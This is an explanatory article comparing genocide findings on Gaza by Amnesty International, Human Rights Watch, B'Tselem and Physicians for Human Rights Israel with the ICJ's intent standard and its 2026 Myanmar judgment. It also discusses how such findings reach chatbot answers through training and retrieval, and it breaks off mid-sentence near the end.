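# Human rights groups' genocide findings as sources for AI answers

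## What a genocide finding by a human rights group is, and how it reaches an AI answer

A genocide determination is a published conclusion by a court, a government, a United Nations body, a scholar or a non-governmental organization (NGO) that an event is or is not genocide. People now put such questions to AI chatbots, about Gaza above all, and the answers often rest on what NGOs have concluded, because on most conflicts no court has ruled. Five groups matter most here:

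- Amnesty International, a membership movement with headquarters in London, concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza.
- Human Rights Watch, a research and advocacy organization in New York, accused Israel in the same month of extermination and "acts of genocide".
- B'Tselem, an Israeli group in Jerusalem that documents abuses in the occupied territories, called the war a genocide in July 2025.
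- Genocide Watch, an American organization that the scholar Gregory Stanton founded, grades countries on a scale of ten "stages" of genocide.
- The Lemkin Institute for Genocide Prevention, also American, publishes alerts and statements; it takes its name from Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide".

Human rights groups' methods differ considerably. None of these groups can summon witnesses or compel governments to hand over documents, and their findings are not legally binding.

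### The legal definition

The legal yardstick is Article II of the Genocide Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948. It has two parts, and a finding of genocide needs both. One is an act from a closed list of five:

- (a) killing members of the group;
- (b) causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- (c) deliberately imposing living conditions meant to bring about the group's physical destruction;
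- (d) imposing measures to prevent births within the group;
- (e) forcibly moving the group's children to another group.

The other part is specific intent, which means the perpetrator must aim to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, "in whole or in part", as such. "In part" means a part substantial enough that its loss would affect the survival of the whole. Destruction means physical or biological destruction, so razing mosques or archives is not genocide by itself, though it may help to show the perpetrators' intent. Just Security's *A “Cramped Interpretation of International Jurisprudence”?*, a critique of Amnesty's Gaza report, points out that even ethnic cleansing is not genocide without the aim to destroy. But the definition does not require anything on the scale of the Holocaust or, in principle, any killing, as Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part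 I)*.

War crimes and crimes against humanity do not require that aim. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of war, such as a soldier shooting a prisoner. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, rape or deportation that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. They include extermination, which is mass killing, including by deadly living conditions, without the specific intent that genocide requires.

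Suppose an army cuts off a city's water and thousands of people die. Depriving civilians of water may be a war crime. If it is part of a wider attack on civilians, the deaths may amount to extermination. It is genocide only if the army cut the water in order to destroy the group the residents belong to. Much of the argument over Gaza is about this question of purpose, and two organizations can agree on nearly every other fact and still name different crimes.

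### How the World Court tests for intent

Leaders seldom announce that they mean to destroy a people, so judges usually have to infer that intent. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court in The Hague that settles disputes between states, has set a demanding test for that inference. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the judges required "fully conclusive" evidence and held that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), they put the rule in its present form, the only-reasonable-inference standard, under which genocidal intent must be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn".

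In practice the judges test whether another explanation, such as counterinsurgency, expulsion or collective punishment, reasonably accounts for the evidence without an intent to destroy the group. If one does, the claim fails, however appalling the acts. Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) describes the whole structure as designed to make findings of genocide rare, and for a long time they were. In the Bosnian case the Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. It did not attribute their conduct to Serbia, which it held responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and failing to help punish it. In the Croatian case it found serious crimes on both sides but no genocidal intent on either.

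Martin separates three questions that the debate about this standard often conflates: how certain the judges must be, what they may infer from conduct, and whether "intent" means purpose or mere knowledge of the likely result. An NGO can answer any of these differently from the Court, and a reader who learns only that the group "concluded it is genocide" cannot tell whether it did.

### The Myanmar judgment of November 2026

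The International Court of Justice has now found a state responsible for committing genocide. Its judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), delivered on 19 November, concerns the Myanmar army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The judges estimated that about 10,000 Rohingya died and found that soldiers had burned all or part of 392 villages, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). They held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide through killing, serious harm and measures to prevent births, which are acts (a), (b) and (d) in the Genocide Convention.

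The claim under (c), living conditions, failed. *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel's Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026) reports that the evidence on food, movement and medical care did not show that the conditions could, over time, have killed a substantial part of the group. This is relevant to Gaza because the NGO findings there rely heavily on living conditions.

The Court did not change the wording of the intent standard. The law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) lists both "fully conclusive" evidence and the only-reasonable-inference test among the rules that the Court kept. The judges did clarify that genocidal intent need not be the only intent. An army can fight insurgents and also mean to destroy a people, so proof of a military aim does not rule out genocidal intent. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, had already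 read the Rohingya killings in a similar way in *The challenge of proving genocide*, as a genocide that served to drive the survivors out.

The judgment departed from the Court's earlier cases in how it handled evidence. Rather than looking for one uniform pattern of military conduct, the majority weighed together decades of discriminatory law, hate speech, earlier operations, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the burning and resettlement of villages. It also allowed itself to draw inferences more freely where Myanmar had withheld information or kept investigators out. The dissenters objected that this approach weakened the test and did not rule out other reasonable explanations. Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the dissenters have a point, since the majority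 was "substantially more flexible" with evidence than the Court had been before, but he considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole.

Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University told Weiss (2026), in *‘Completely incoherent’*, that "formally the bar remains the same" but also that genocide has become easier to prove. Amichai Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, go further and argue that the new approach makes genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Lawyers who disagree about whether the outcome was right do seem to agree that the test is the same and that there are now more ways to meet it.

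The Court has also reaffirmed that a killing can count as a listed act under the Convention even if it was lawful in war, as Milanovic explains in a second EJIL: Talk! post. Whether an army obeyed the laws of war can still help to show what it intended. The *Just Security* critique of Amnesty had assumed that, in a war, only killings that break the laws of war count. The critics' arguments and the NGO reports both date from before the judgment, so a chatbot that repeats either needs to give its date.

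### Who decides, and with what authority

Determinations come from bodies with very different powers.

| Who concludes | What the conclusion does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Binds the states in the case; convicts no individual | Myanmar, 2026 |
| Criminal courts | Convict or acquit individuals | The Yugoslavia tribunal on Srebrenica |
| UN commissions of inquiry | Report facts and legal views to a UN body; bind no state | Gaza, September 2025 |
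| Governments | Declare that government's own position | The United States and Canada on the Rohingya |
| Scholars' associations | Record the opinion of the members who voted | Genocide scholars on Gaza, August 2025 |
| NGOs | Publish the organization's own conclusion | Amnesty International on Gaza, December 2024 |

Even the ICJ cannot enforce its rulings. Regan explains in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* that the court sends them to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act.

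The findings in the lower rows are not binding, but they still have value. The United States and Canada had called the Rohingya killings genocide well before the Court did. UN fact-finders usually ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" something, a lower threshold than the Court's, so the judges in the Myanmar case treated the UN mission's reports with some caution. They still judged its methods rigorous and relied on its work. NGO evidence also came before the judges, although Myanmar's counsel, quoted by Courthouse News, objected that citing an NGO report does not prove the fact cited.

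South Africa had to allege genocide to bring Israel before the ICJ, because the Genocide Convention was its only basis for jurisdiction. An NGO, by contrast, can accuse a government of any crime it thinks the evidence supports. The *Just Security* critique cites this freedom in questioning why Amnesty chose the accusation that is hardest to prove. The limit on jurisdiction also means that the judges in the Gaza case will rule on genocide but not on war crimes, so their silence on war crimes will not indicate whether any were committed.

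### South Africa v. Israel, and the word "plausible"

South Africa filed its case on 29 December 2023, and three years later the Court has not ruled on whether Israel has committed genocide. In its written defence, filed in March 2026, Israel rejected the allegations and said its campaign targeted Hamas and other armed groups, according to JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*. South Africa's reply is due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's response on 22 May 2029. The judges have not scheduled a hearing on the merits, and The Times of Israel, in *ICJ ruling on Myanmar presents new difficulties for Israel’s fight*, expects no decision before 2030.

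The Myanmar judgment will influence that case but won't decide it. Milanovic notes that most of the Rohingya victims were under soldiers' control when they died, whereas most deaths in Gaza occurred during hostilities. Shany, in JTA's *Israel ‘should be concerned’ by Myanmar ICJ genocide ruling, legal experts say*, sees reason for Israel's lawyers to worry. But the armed groups also differ, since the Rohingya militia attacked with fewer than 100 firearms, while Hamas had tens of thousands of fighters.

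So far the Court has issued provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect the parties' rights while a case runs. Before granting them, judges check, among other things, whether the rights the applicant wants to protect are "plausible". On 26 January 2024 they held that some of these rights were, including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from genocide. They held separately that there was a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights. They did not hold that Israel was plausibly committing genocide. This is a very common misreading of the orders, and Joan Donoghue, who presided over the Court at the time, corrected it in a BBC interview in April 2024.

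The mistaken version still circulates widely. *Myanmar Ruling Puts Israel in the Dock*, an opinion piece in Savage Minds, says the Court found a "plausible risk" that Palestinians were being subjected to genocide, which merges the two holdings into one that the judges never made. It would also be wrong to treat "plausible" as a formality, because the judges reached it after reviewing casualty figures, UN officials' accounts of conditions in Gaza and statements by Israeli leaders. They then ordered Israel, by large majorities, to take steps to prevent genocidal acts. An accurate answer reports the orders and adds that the Court has made no finding on whether genocide took place.

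A UN commission of inquiry's finding on Gaza also influences public debate. In September 2025 the commission, made up of three independent experts and chaired by Navi Pillay, concluded that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention with genocidal intent. The exception was the forcible transfer of children. Israel rejected the finding as a politically motivated fabrication. The commissioners report to the UN Human Rights Council and do not speak for the United Nations as a whole.

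The International Association of Genocide Scholars, which has about 500 members, passed a resolution on 31 August 2025 declaring that Israel's conduct in Gaza meets the Convention's definition of genocide. Fewer than a third of the members voted, and 86 percent of those who did were in favour. Critics objected that people with no expertise in the subject can join.

### Two routes into an answer

An NGO report can reach a chatbot's answer through training or through retrieval.

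Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the model until it predicts that text well. The model retains something more like a blend of what many documents had in common than a copy of each one, and it tends to reproduce frequently repeated statements most reliably. Amnesty's report on Gaza is a single document of several hundred pages, while news stories, encyclopedia entries, speeches and social media posts about it are far more numerous. A model that answers from recall is therefore probably reproducing what others have said about the report more than its text.

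Secondary accounts drop distinctions between these findings. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025), a study of more than 14,000 news articles about the war, mentions in passing in its introduction that Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the UN had all declared the war a genocide. This is true of Amnesty, but Human Rights Watch used the narrower phrase "acts of genocide", whose meaning lawyers dispute, and the UN as an organization has not declared the war a genocide. The slip is small, and nobody knows whether any model trained on that sentence. But similar text is plentiful, and a model trained on enough of it would probably conflate the three bodies' positions in the same way.

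Recall from training data also becomes outdated. A model whose training data ended before 19 November 2026 would wrongly state that the ICJ had never held a state responsible for committing genocide.

Retrieval is the chatbot's search for web pages while it answers. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the software gives the model passages from some of them. The model then writes an answer and usually links to the pages it used. Retrieval can make up for the model's out-of-date information, but it also makes the answer depend on which pages rank highly, which allow automated access, and which are written so that passages are easy to extract.

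The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Does Amnesty International Describe Israel’s Actions as Genocide and Apartheid* (August 2026) is a web page that closely fits that process. Its title is almost exactly the question a user might type. Its headings are further questions, and several of the answers open with a single word ("Yes." "Fifteen." "No.") before giving detail. The page quotes Amnesty's conclusion correctly and surrounds it with legal objections, the dissent of Amnesty's own Israeli section and figures from the Israeli government. A copy is in the US Justice Department's register of material from agents of foreign interests. A chatbot that retrieved this page instead of Amnesty's report could state the finding accurately and still pass on someone else's selection of context.

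Outside observers often can't easily tell which route produced a given sentence. A link shows that the system retrieved a page, but training may have already inclined the model towards the same conclusion, and what the model recalls can affect both the queries it writes and the passages it relies on. No published study appears to have directly measured how much weight models give to NGO genocide findings by either route.

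## What Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and B'Tselem concluded about Gaza

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and B'Tselem published their findings on Gaza within eight months of one another. All three accuse Israel of grave crimes against Palestinians, but the accusations differ. Amnesty examined the whole military campaign and found genocide. Human Rights Watch examined one policy, the deprivation of water, and stopped short of finding genocide. B'Tselem also found genocide, but it used a broader concept of genocide and left most of the legal argument to others.

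### Amnesty International's case for genocide

Amnesty International's *‘You Feel Like You Are Subhuman’* (2024) covers the nine months from 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, to early July 2024, though some of its statistics run to October 2024. Researchers interviewed 212 people, including survivors, witnesses, health workers, local officials and aid staff. They also examined satellite images, videos and photographs, and relied heavily on data from UN agencies and from the health ministry in Hamas-run Gaza. Amnesty wrote repeatedly to the Israeli authorities over almost a year and received no substantive reply.

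Amnesty's argument follows the Convention's definition of genocide. Amnesty first finds that Palestinians are a protected group and that those in Gaza, about 40 percent of the Palestinians in the occupied territory, are a substantial part of it. It then finds that Israel committed three of the five listed acts: killing, causing serious harm, and imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group. It discusses intent last, in about 80 pages.

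The evidence for killing and serious harm comes mainly from 15 air strikes between 7 October 2023 and 20 April 2024. They hit 12 homes and other residential buildings, a church, a street and a market, and killed at least 334 civilians, including at least 141 children. One strike, on a three-storey house in Rafah on 14 December 2023, killed a retired surgeon and 30 other civilians, 11 of them children. Amnesty International found no evidence of a military target at any of the sites. At least five of the strikes came between 11 pm and 4 am, when families were likely to be asleep. Eleven strikes hit places south of Wadi Gaza, where Israel had told people in the north to flee.

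Amnesty describes these cases as a small fraction of the attacks, but one that indicates a pattern. The cases are not a random sample, and their victims are less than 1 percent of the 42,010 deaths the health ministry had recorded by October 2024. They can show that such strikes happened repeatedly, but not how common they were among the tens of thousands of strikes on Gaza.

The evidence on living conditions is much broader. Amnesty attributes the hunger and disease in Gaza to the combined effect of destroyed homes, farmland, hospitals and water systems, repeated mass displacement, and the obstruction of aid. Much of the data comes from UN agencies, but some of the most telling evidence comes from Amnesty's own research. Its researchers used satellite images and videos posted by soldiers to trace how the army widened the "buffer zone" along the border fence to about 16 percent of Gaza. More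 than 90 percent of the buildings there are gone, and the army did much of the damage with bulldozers and hand-laid explosives after it had taken control of the land. Israel says that Hamas had tunnel shafts and rocket launchers in farming areas, but combat cannot easily explain destruction on that scale after the fighting has moved on.

As evidence of intent, Amnesty cites both this pattern of conduct and statements by Israelis. It collected 102 statements by officials, officers and members of parliament that dehumanized Palestinians, or called for or justified crimes against them. It singled out 22 made by the president, high-ranking officers, and members of the war and security cabinets. It also analysed 62 videos, recordings and photographs of soldiers, half of which contained calls to destroy or "erase" Gaza or similar language. It treats the demolition of mosques and universities as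 further evidence of intent.

Any argument from this evidence to genocidal intent must account for Israel's war against Hamas. Amnesty argues that a state can intend to destroy a group while also pursuing military goals ("dual intent") or as a means of achieving them ("instrumental intent"). Every army at war has military goals, so if these ruled out genocidal intent, the Convention's ban on genocide in wartime would never apply.

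Amnesty then tries to eliminate other explanations for Israel's conduct. It accepts that Hamas operated among civilians, but argues that this does not account for the 15 strikes or the blocking of aid. It rejects recklessness because the restrictions on aid were precise and deliberate, and because acts such as torture are intentional by definition. Some observers suggest that Israel wanted only to destroy Hamas and did not care what happened to Palestinians. Amnesty replies that this would be either recklessness, which it has already rejected, or an intent to destroy Palestinians as a means of destroying Hamas. It concludes that genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference.

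Some of these steps are stronger than others. A soldier who tortures a prisoner acts deliberately, but that does not show that the soldier or the government means to destroy the prisoner's people. Indifference is not necessarily instrumental intent either, since a commander may accept enormous civilian losses without needing or wanting them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the cumulative claim that so many harmful policies, continued for so long despite so many warnings, have no reasonable explanation other than intent to destroy the group.

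Amnesty's wording also varies in strength. In the executive summary, it finds "sufficient evidence to believe" that Israel's conduct amounts to genocide, and in the press release, Amnesty International (2024) finds a "sufficient basis to conclude" it. In the discussion of intent, Amnesty concludes that genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference. The first phrase sounds more like the threshold used by UN fact-finders than the one used by the ICJ. A chatbot that quotes only one of these passages can make the finding look more cautious or more certain than it is. Amnesty assessed the state's responsibility, not the guilt of individuals, and called for further investigation by the ICJ and the UN commission of inquiry.

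### Why Human Rights Watch stopped at "may amount to"

Human Rights Watch's *Extermination and Acts of Genocide* (2024) came out two weeks after Amnesty's report and is much narrower. It covers whether Israel deliberately deprived people in Gaza of water between October 2023 and September 2024. Researchers interviewed 66 Palestinians from Gaza, 31 health professionals, 15 UN and aid workers, and four employees of Gaza's water utility. They also used satellite images and verified videos. The Israeli authorities did not answer two letters from Human Rights Watch.

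On 9 October 2023 Israel cut off the water it piped into Gaza, about 12 percent of the territory's supply but more than half of its drinking water. It restored part of the flow at the end of the month. By then it had also cut the electricity and restricted the fuel that pumps and desalination plants run on. Aid agencies estimated that people had between two and nine litres a day for all purposes, below the emergency minimum of 15. Ground forces apparently razed the solar panels that powered four of Gaza's six wastewater plants, and soldiers filmed themselves blowing up a reservoir. As in Amnesty's report, the evidence hardest to dismiss comes from places the army already controlled.

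The evidence on deaths is less direct. By 25 June 2024 the health ministry had reported 34 deaths from starvation and dehydration. Human Rights Watch believes the real number is probably in the thousands, because doctors described many more such deaths and the health system could no longer track them. That inference is reasonable, but the number is an estimate, and extermination requires mass killing. In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the lack of food, water and other necessities had created conditions calculated to destroy part of Gaza's population, but they could not determine that all the elements of extermination were present. Human Rights Watch presumes that the missing element was mass killing, and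 notes that the judges' evidence ended in May.

Human Rights Watch nevertheless found every element of extermination. It argued that officials either intended to cause deaths on a large scale or knew the likely consequences and recklessly disregarded them. It did not need to choose between the two for extermination, but it would have had to for genocide, because a perpetrator who merely disregards the consequences does not aim to destroy a group.

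The phrase "acts of genocide" comes from the Convention's list of acts. Depriving a population of water fits act (c), on living conditions, which Human Rights Watch notes is defined almost identically to extermination. On specific intent, it quotes the only-reasonable-inference standard and calls it difficult to meet. It lists evidence suggesting such intent, including officials' statements and Israel's defiance of the ICJ's orders on aid. But it concludes only that intent "may be inferred" and that the acts "may amount to the crime of genocide". It does not claim in that conclusion to have ruled out other reasonable explanations.

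The phrase "acts of genocide" is awkward because act (c) includes a purpose. The conditions must be "calculated to bring about" the group's physical destruction, and Human Rights Watch says they were. A reader may fairly wonder how officials could impose such conditions without intending to destroy the group. The organization probably uses "act" for the conduct alone and "crime" for the conduct together with specific intent. In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2024) supports this reading by explaining that genocide requires "committing acts of genocide with genocidal intent" and leaving open whether that intent existed.

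Human Rights Watch goes further on officials' speech. Its press release states that some of the calls to cut off water, fuel and aid amounted to direct and public incitement to genocide, while the full report says only that the evidence "strongly" indicates this. A person who incites genocide must also intend it, according to the case law the report cites. Human Rights Watch therefore comes close to attributing genocidal intent to individual speakers while leaving open whether the state had it.

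News coverage repeated the wording but did not always convey the distinction between an "act" and the "crime" of genocide. Reuters' *Human Rights Watch says Israel’s deprivation of water in Gaza is act of genocide* (2024) quotes the organization correctly, but a reader unfamiliar with that distinction would probably take the headline as a finding of genocide.

### B'Tselem's "Our Genocide" and the physicians' report

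B'Tselem released its report in Jerusalem on 28 July 2025, at the same time as a companion report by Physicians for Human Rights Israel (PHRI), which works on health, according to FIDH's *B’Tselem and Physicians for Human Rights Israel* (2025). JURIST's *Israeli rights groups accuse Israel of genocide in Gaza* (2025) describes the two groups as the first Israel-based rights groups to accuse their own state of genocide.

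B'Tselem's *Our Genocide* (2025) is 88 pages long and covers more than 20 months. It includes events that the other two organizations could not have considered, such as Israel's return to war in March 2025 and the killing of people around aid distribution centres. B'Tselem's field researchers had escaped from Gaza but kept collecting testimony from hundreds of residents by telephone and voice message. The rest of the evidence comes from UN bodies, other rights groups, journalists and academic studies. The report also describes abuses in the West Bank and inside Israel, but B'Tselem finds genocide only in Gaza and warns that it could spread.

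Amnesty and B'Tselem give different figures for the share of the dead who were children, women or older people. Amnesty reported just under 60 percent of the 40,717 dead whom the health ministry had fully identified by October 2024. B'Tselem, citing a ministry breakdown from June 2025, gives 10 percent women, 18 percent minors and 5 percent elderly, or 33 percent altogether. With a total of about 58,000 deaths, B'Tselem's share would be about 19,000 people, fewer than the roughly 24,000 implied by Amnesty's earlier figure. At least one breakdown must be wrong or use different categories, so a chatbot should not repeat either without checking it against the ministry's own data.

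B'Tselem adopts the Convention's definition but adds a broader framework from Raphael Lemkin, who saw genocide as a coordinated attack on the foundations of a group's life. This is why it devotes so much space to schools, families, the press and historical sites, which the Convention's list does not cover. The framework also affects B'Tselem's conclusion, which is that Israel is acting "to intentionally destroy Palestinian society in the Gaza Strip". Its director, Yuli Novak, called this "the exact definition of genocide" in +972 Magazine's *‘Our genocide’* (2025). A society can collapse while most of its members survive, so this accusation is closer to Lemkin's definition than to the legal one, which requires an aim of physical or biological destruction. Elsewhere, however, the report does attribute to Israel an intent to destroy Palestinians in Gaza as a group.

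B'Tselem discusses intent briefly. It infers intent from Israeli leaders' awareness of what their open-fire and starvation policies would do, the systematic destruction of what civilians need to live, the decision to carry on despite warnings, and statements that made the whole population a target. It mentions the only-reasonable-inference standard and denies that the aim of destroying Hamas could explain what happened. It gives less attention to other explanations, such as expulsion. B'Tselem itself reports that the government made ethnic cleansing an official war aim, and expulsion was the kind of purpose that defeated Croatia's claim at the ICJ. It would be awkward for Israel to argue that its aim was expulsion, but a court would have to consider that explanation.

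B'Tselem refers readers to Amnesty's report, PHRI's work, South Africa's filings and reports by UN experts for a thorough legal analysis. B'Tselem's testimony and account of 2025 are its own, but its report is not a second, independent test of Amnesty's legal reasoning. This matters when counting the organizations that have found genocide. The report also repeats the common misreading of the ICJ's use of "plausible".

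In its legal and medical analysis, PHRI cites attacks on hospitals, limits on medical aid and evacuations, and the targeting of medical staff, and concludes that the campaign meets the Convention's criteria for genocide, The Jerusalem Post reports. Arab News' *Major Israeli rights groups brand Gaza campaign ‘genocide’* quotes the report's description of a "deliberate and systematic destruction" of the health system. PHRI reached a full finding of genocide on a subject about as narrow as Human Rights Watch's, so the narrow focus on water cannot by itself explain Human Rights Watch's caution.

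### The findings compared

| Body | Date | Scope | Main evidence | Treatment of intent | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | December 2024 | Israel's campaign in Gaza, October 2023 to July 2024 | 212 interviews, 15 air strikes, imagery, UN data, 102 officials' statements | Argues that genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference and can coexist with military aims | Israel "committed and is committing genocide against Palestinians in Gaza" |
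| Human Rights Watch | December 2024 | Deprivation of water in Gaza, October 2023 to September 2024 | 116 interviews, imagery, health and water data | Says that intent "may be inferred" | Extermination and "acts of genocide", which "may amount to the crime of genocide" |
| B’Tselem | July 2025 | Gaza from October 2023, with related abuses elsewhere | Hundreds of testimonies, UN and press reports, scholarship | Infers it from conduct and statements; refers readers to others for the full legal analysis | "Israel is committing genocide against Palestinians in the Gaza Strip" |
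| Physicians for Human Rights Israel | July 2025 | Gaza's health system | Attacks on hospitals and staff, limits on medical aid and evacuation | Finds "a deliberate policy aimed at harming the Palestinian population as a group" | The campaign meets the Convention's criteria for genocide |

Amnesty has since repeated its conclusion. Its annual report of April 2025 called the war a "live-streamed genocide", according to Antiwar.com's *Amnesty International* (2025). When the UN commission of inquiry reached its own finding that September, Amnesty welcomed it as one of a growing number of findings that agree. Human Rights Watch's "may amount to" wording dates from December 2024 and B'Tselem's finding from July 2025. An answer written in December 2026 should give those dates and check for later statements before presenting either as the group's current position.

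### Did Amnesty loosen the test for intent?

The main legal objection to Amnesty's report is that it reached its conclusion by changing the legal standard. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, who later criticized the Myanmar judgment, make this objection in Just Security. They focus on a passage in which Amnesty warns that the ICJ's rulings "can be read extremely narrowly", so that a state with a military goal could never also have genocidal intent. Amnesty calls that reading "overly cramped". Cohen and Shany take this as an attack on the standard itself, which requires genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. They argue that Amnesty's finding can stand, if at all, only if the law changes.

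Amnesty's text does not support quite so strong a charge. Four pages later, Amnesty accepts that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from a pattern of conduct, and adds that the state can have other goals as well. Cohen and Shany agree with that last point, and the ICJ has since confirmed it in the Myanmar case. Still, Cohen and Shany's suspicion had some basis. Amnesty also quotes a dissenting judge who thought the Court's threshold too high, and six governments, including those of Britain, France and Germany, that warned against making genocide almost impossible to prove. These quotations suggest that Amnesty was not entirely content with the existing test.

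The law professor Adil Haque defends Amnesty's reading in *The Amnesty International Report on Genocide in Gaza*, a reply that Just Security published alongside the critique. He discloses that he saw an advance copy of Amnesty's report and spoke on its panel at the launch. He argues that the test is met if a state's other aims cannot *fully* explain its conduct, so that the pattern makes sense only when the state also intended to destroy the group.

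At Srebrenica, for example, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys and expelled about 25,000 women, children and older men. A wish to remove a military threat could explain why they killed fighters, but they also killed elderly and disabled civilians. A wish to take the territory could explain the expulsions but not the massacre. Only an explanation that included an intent to destroy the group accounted for all of these acts. In the Croatian case, by contrast, the ICJ thought the aim of driving Croats out was enough to explain the killings.

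Cohen and Shany would probably accept most of this as a statement of the law. They agree that the inference fails if the evidence reasonably points to some other intention. The two sides mainly disagree about whether any other explanation adequately accounts for what happened in Gaza.

The critics have a strong point about the air strikes. Amnesty had no staff in Gaza and relied on remote interviews with 74 people about the 15 attacks. Residents may not know that a fighter is next door or that a tunnel runs under the building, and Amnesty could not know what Israeli planners believed when they chose a target. A strike may also miss its target. Cohen and Shany argue that Amnesty in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a lack of evidence for a military target as evidence that Israel meant to kill civilians. This argument does not apply to the demolitions in areas the army already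 held.

The two sides also interpret the officials' statements differently. In a speech on 28 October 2023, Netanyahu told Israelis to remember Amalek, a people God orders the Israelites to destroy in the Bible. Amnesty interprets this as a call for destruction. Cohen and Shany respond that Netanyahu invoked the command to remember Amalek, not the command to destroy it, and said in the same speech that the army was doing everything possible to avoid harming uninvolved people. They also object that ministers such as Bezalel Smotrich and Itamar Ben-Gvir, who made some of the most extreme remarks, were not in the small war cabinet that directed the fighting.

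Amnesty did separate senior figures from others, so the complaint that it failed to distinguish between speakers is overstated. But its senior group includes the wider security cabinet, to which Smotrich belonged. Amnesty argues that such ministers should be included because the government depended on them. Both Smotrich and Ben-Gvir threatened to leave the coalition if Netanyahu dropped the planned assault on Rafah. Amnesty also addresses some contrary evidence. It quotes a February 2024 letter in which the chief of staff told commanders that the army was not on a spree of "killing, revenge, or genocide", and notes that soldiers kept posting videos that celebrated destruction.

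Cohen and Shany also point out that Israel issued warnings, opened aid routes and facilitated vaccinations, and that it could have killed far more people than it did. Haque replies that a state may hold back because it needs its allies. Israel promised more aid in April 2024, after an ICJ order and after its forces killed workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. Deliveries fell again in May and reached their lowest point in October. The killers at Srebrenica also held back, partly because they feared the international reaction, and judges still found that genocide had occurred.

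Haque also argues that a government merely indifferent to Palestinian lives would have changed course under so much pressure, since it had little to lose by letting in food. This is a fairly good argument against indifference as the explanation, but a weaker one against coercion, because a government withholding food to force Hamas to surrender or release hostages would have had a reason to resist the pressure. Human Rights Watch cites senior Israelis who called for such coercion.

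Haque concedes that this kind of objection has "more legal substance": the evidence might show collective punishment, forced displacement and the deliberate killing of civilians without an overall aim of destroying the group. Amnesty answers that the acts must be considered together, because blocking aid while destroying hospitals does far more damage than either alone. Haque adds that Israel's leaders seemed to recognize no number of civilian deaths as too many. That claim is hard to test because it concerns what they would have done. Reasonable lawyers can disagree about it, and it seems to be the part of the case for genocide most open to challenge.

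Cohen and Shany call living conditions in Gaza unbearable and want investigators to pursue the violations that Amnesty documented. They do not defend Israel's conduct of the war, and a chatbot that says they cleared Israel of wrongdoing would misreport them.

### Israel's rejection and the dissent inside Amnesty

Israel rejects all of these findings. It responded to Human Rights Watch by saying that "the truth is the complete opposite of HRW's lies" (Democracy Now!, 2024), and it called the accusations by B'Tselem and PHRI "baseless", according to DW. Israel says it respects international law and is defending itself after the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led groups killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. It says the war's aims are to defeat Hamas and bring the hostages home. It blames the scale of the harm on Hamas, which it accuses of fighting from among civilians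 and diverting aid.

Self-defence may justify going to war, but not genocide. The claims about Israel's aims matter more here because they offer another explanation for the conduct, and the intent test depends on whether there is one. Human Rights Watch records that Israel also argued at the ICJ that its efforts to limit civilian harm and let in aid show it had no genocidal intent. An answer that adds only "Israel denies this" leaves out these arguments about intent, which bear on the legal question.

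Amnesty's Israeli section also rejected the conclusion when the report came out. The section said it had taken no part in the research and did not accept that genocide had been proved. But it called the scale of killing and destruction in Gaza horrific, and said Israel might have committed serious crimes that needed investigation. In January 2025 Amnesty's international board suspended the section for two years. The board cited anti-Palestinian racism within the section and the section's public efforts to discredit Amnesty's research.

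The dissent is relevant evidence because it shows that people inside the movement who followed the war closely were not persuaded of genocidal intent. The suspension does not make them wrong, since it was a disciplinary decision and not a legal ruling. The dissent is also not a finding that Israel acted lawfully. Amnesty's Israeli section disputed the word "genocide" but agreed that the situation was appalling.

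### Testing one sentence

Readers can use these reports to check what a language model says about them, though not to learn how much weight the model gives them. For example, they could check this sentence, which a chatbot might well produce: "Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and B'Tselem concluded that Israel is committing genocide."

- "Amnesty" is correct. It reached that conclusion in December 2024 and has repeated it.
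- "Human Rights Watch" is wrong on the text of its report. It concluded that Israel was responsible for extermination and "acts of genocide", and left open whether this was the crime of genocide.
- "B'Tselem" is correct, although it relied on a broader framework as well as the legal definition.
- "Israel" is acceptable shorthand for the state. It would be wrong to read the sentence as a finding about the guilt of particular leaders or soldiers.
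- "Is committing" was the organizations' own tense in 2024 and 2025. Without dates, it turns findings about those periods into a claim about today.
- "Concluded" is the right verb for the organizations, but the sentence does not tell the reader that the ICJ has yet to rule or that Israel disputes the findings.

Replacing Human Rights Watch with Physicians for Human Rights Israel would make the list of organizations correct. If the answer keeps Human Rights Watch, it needs a second sentence:

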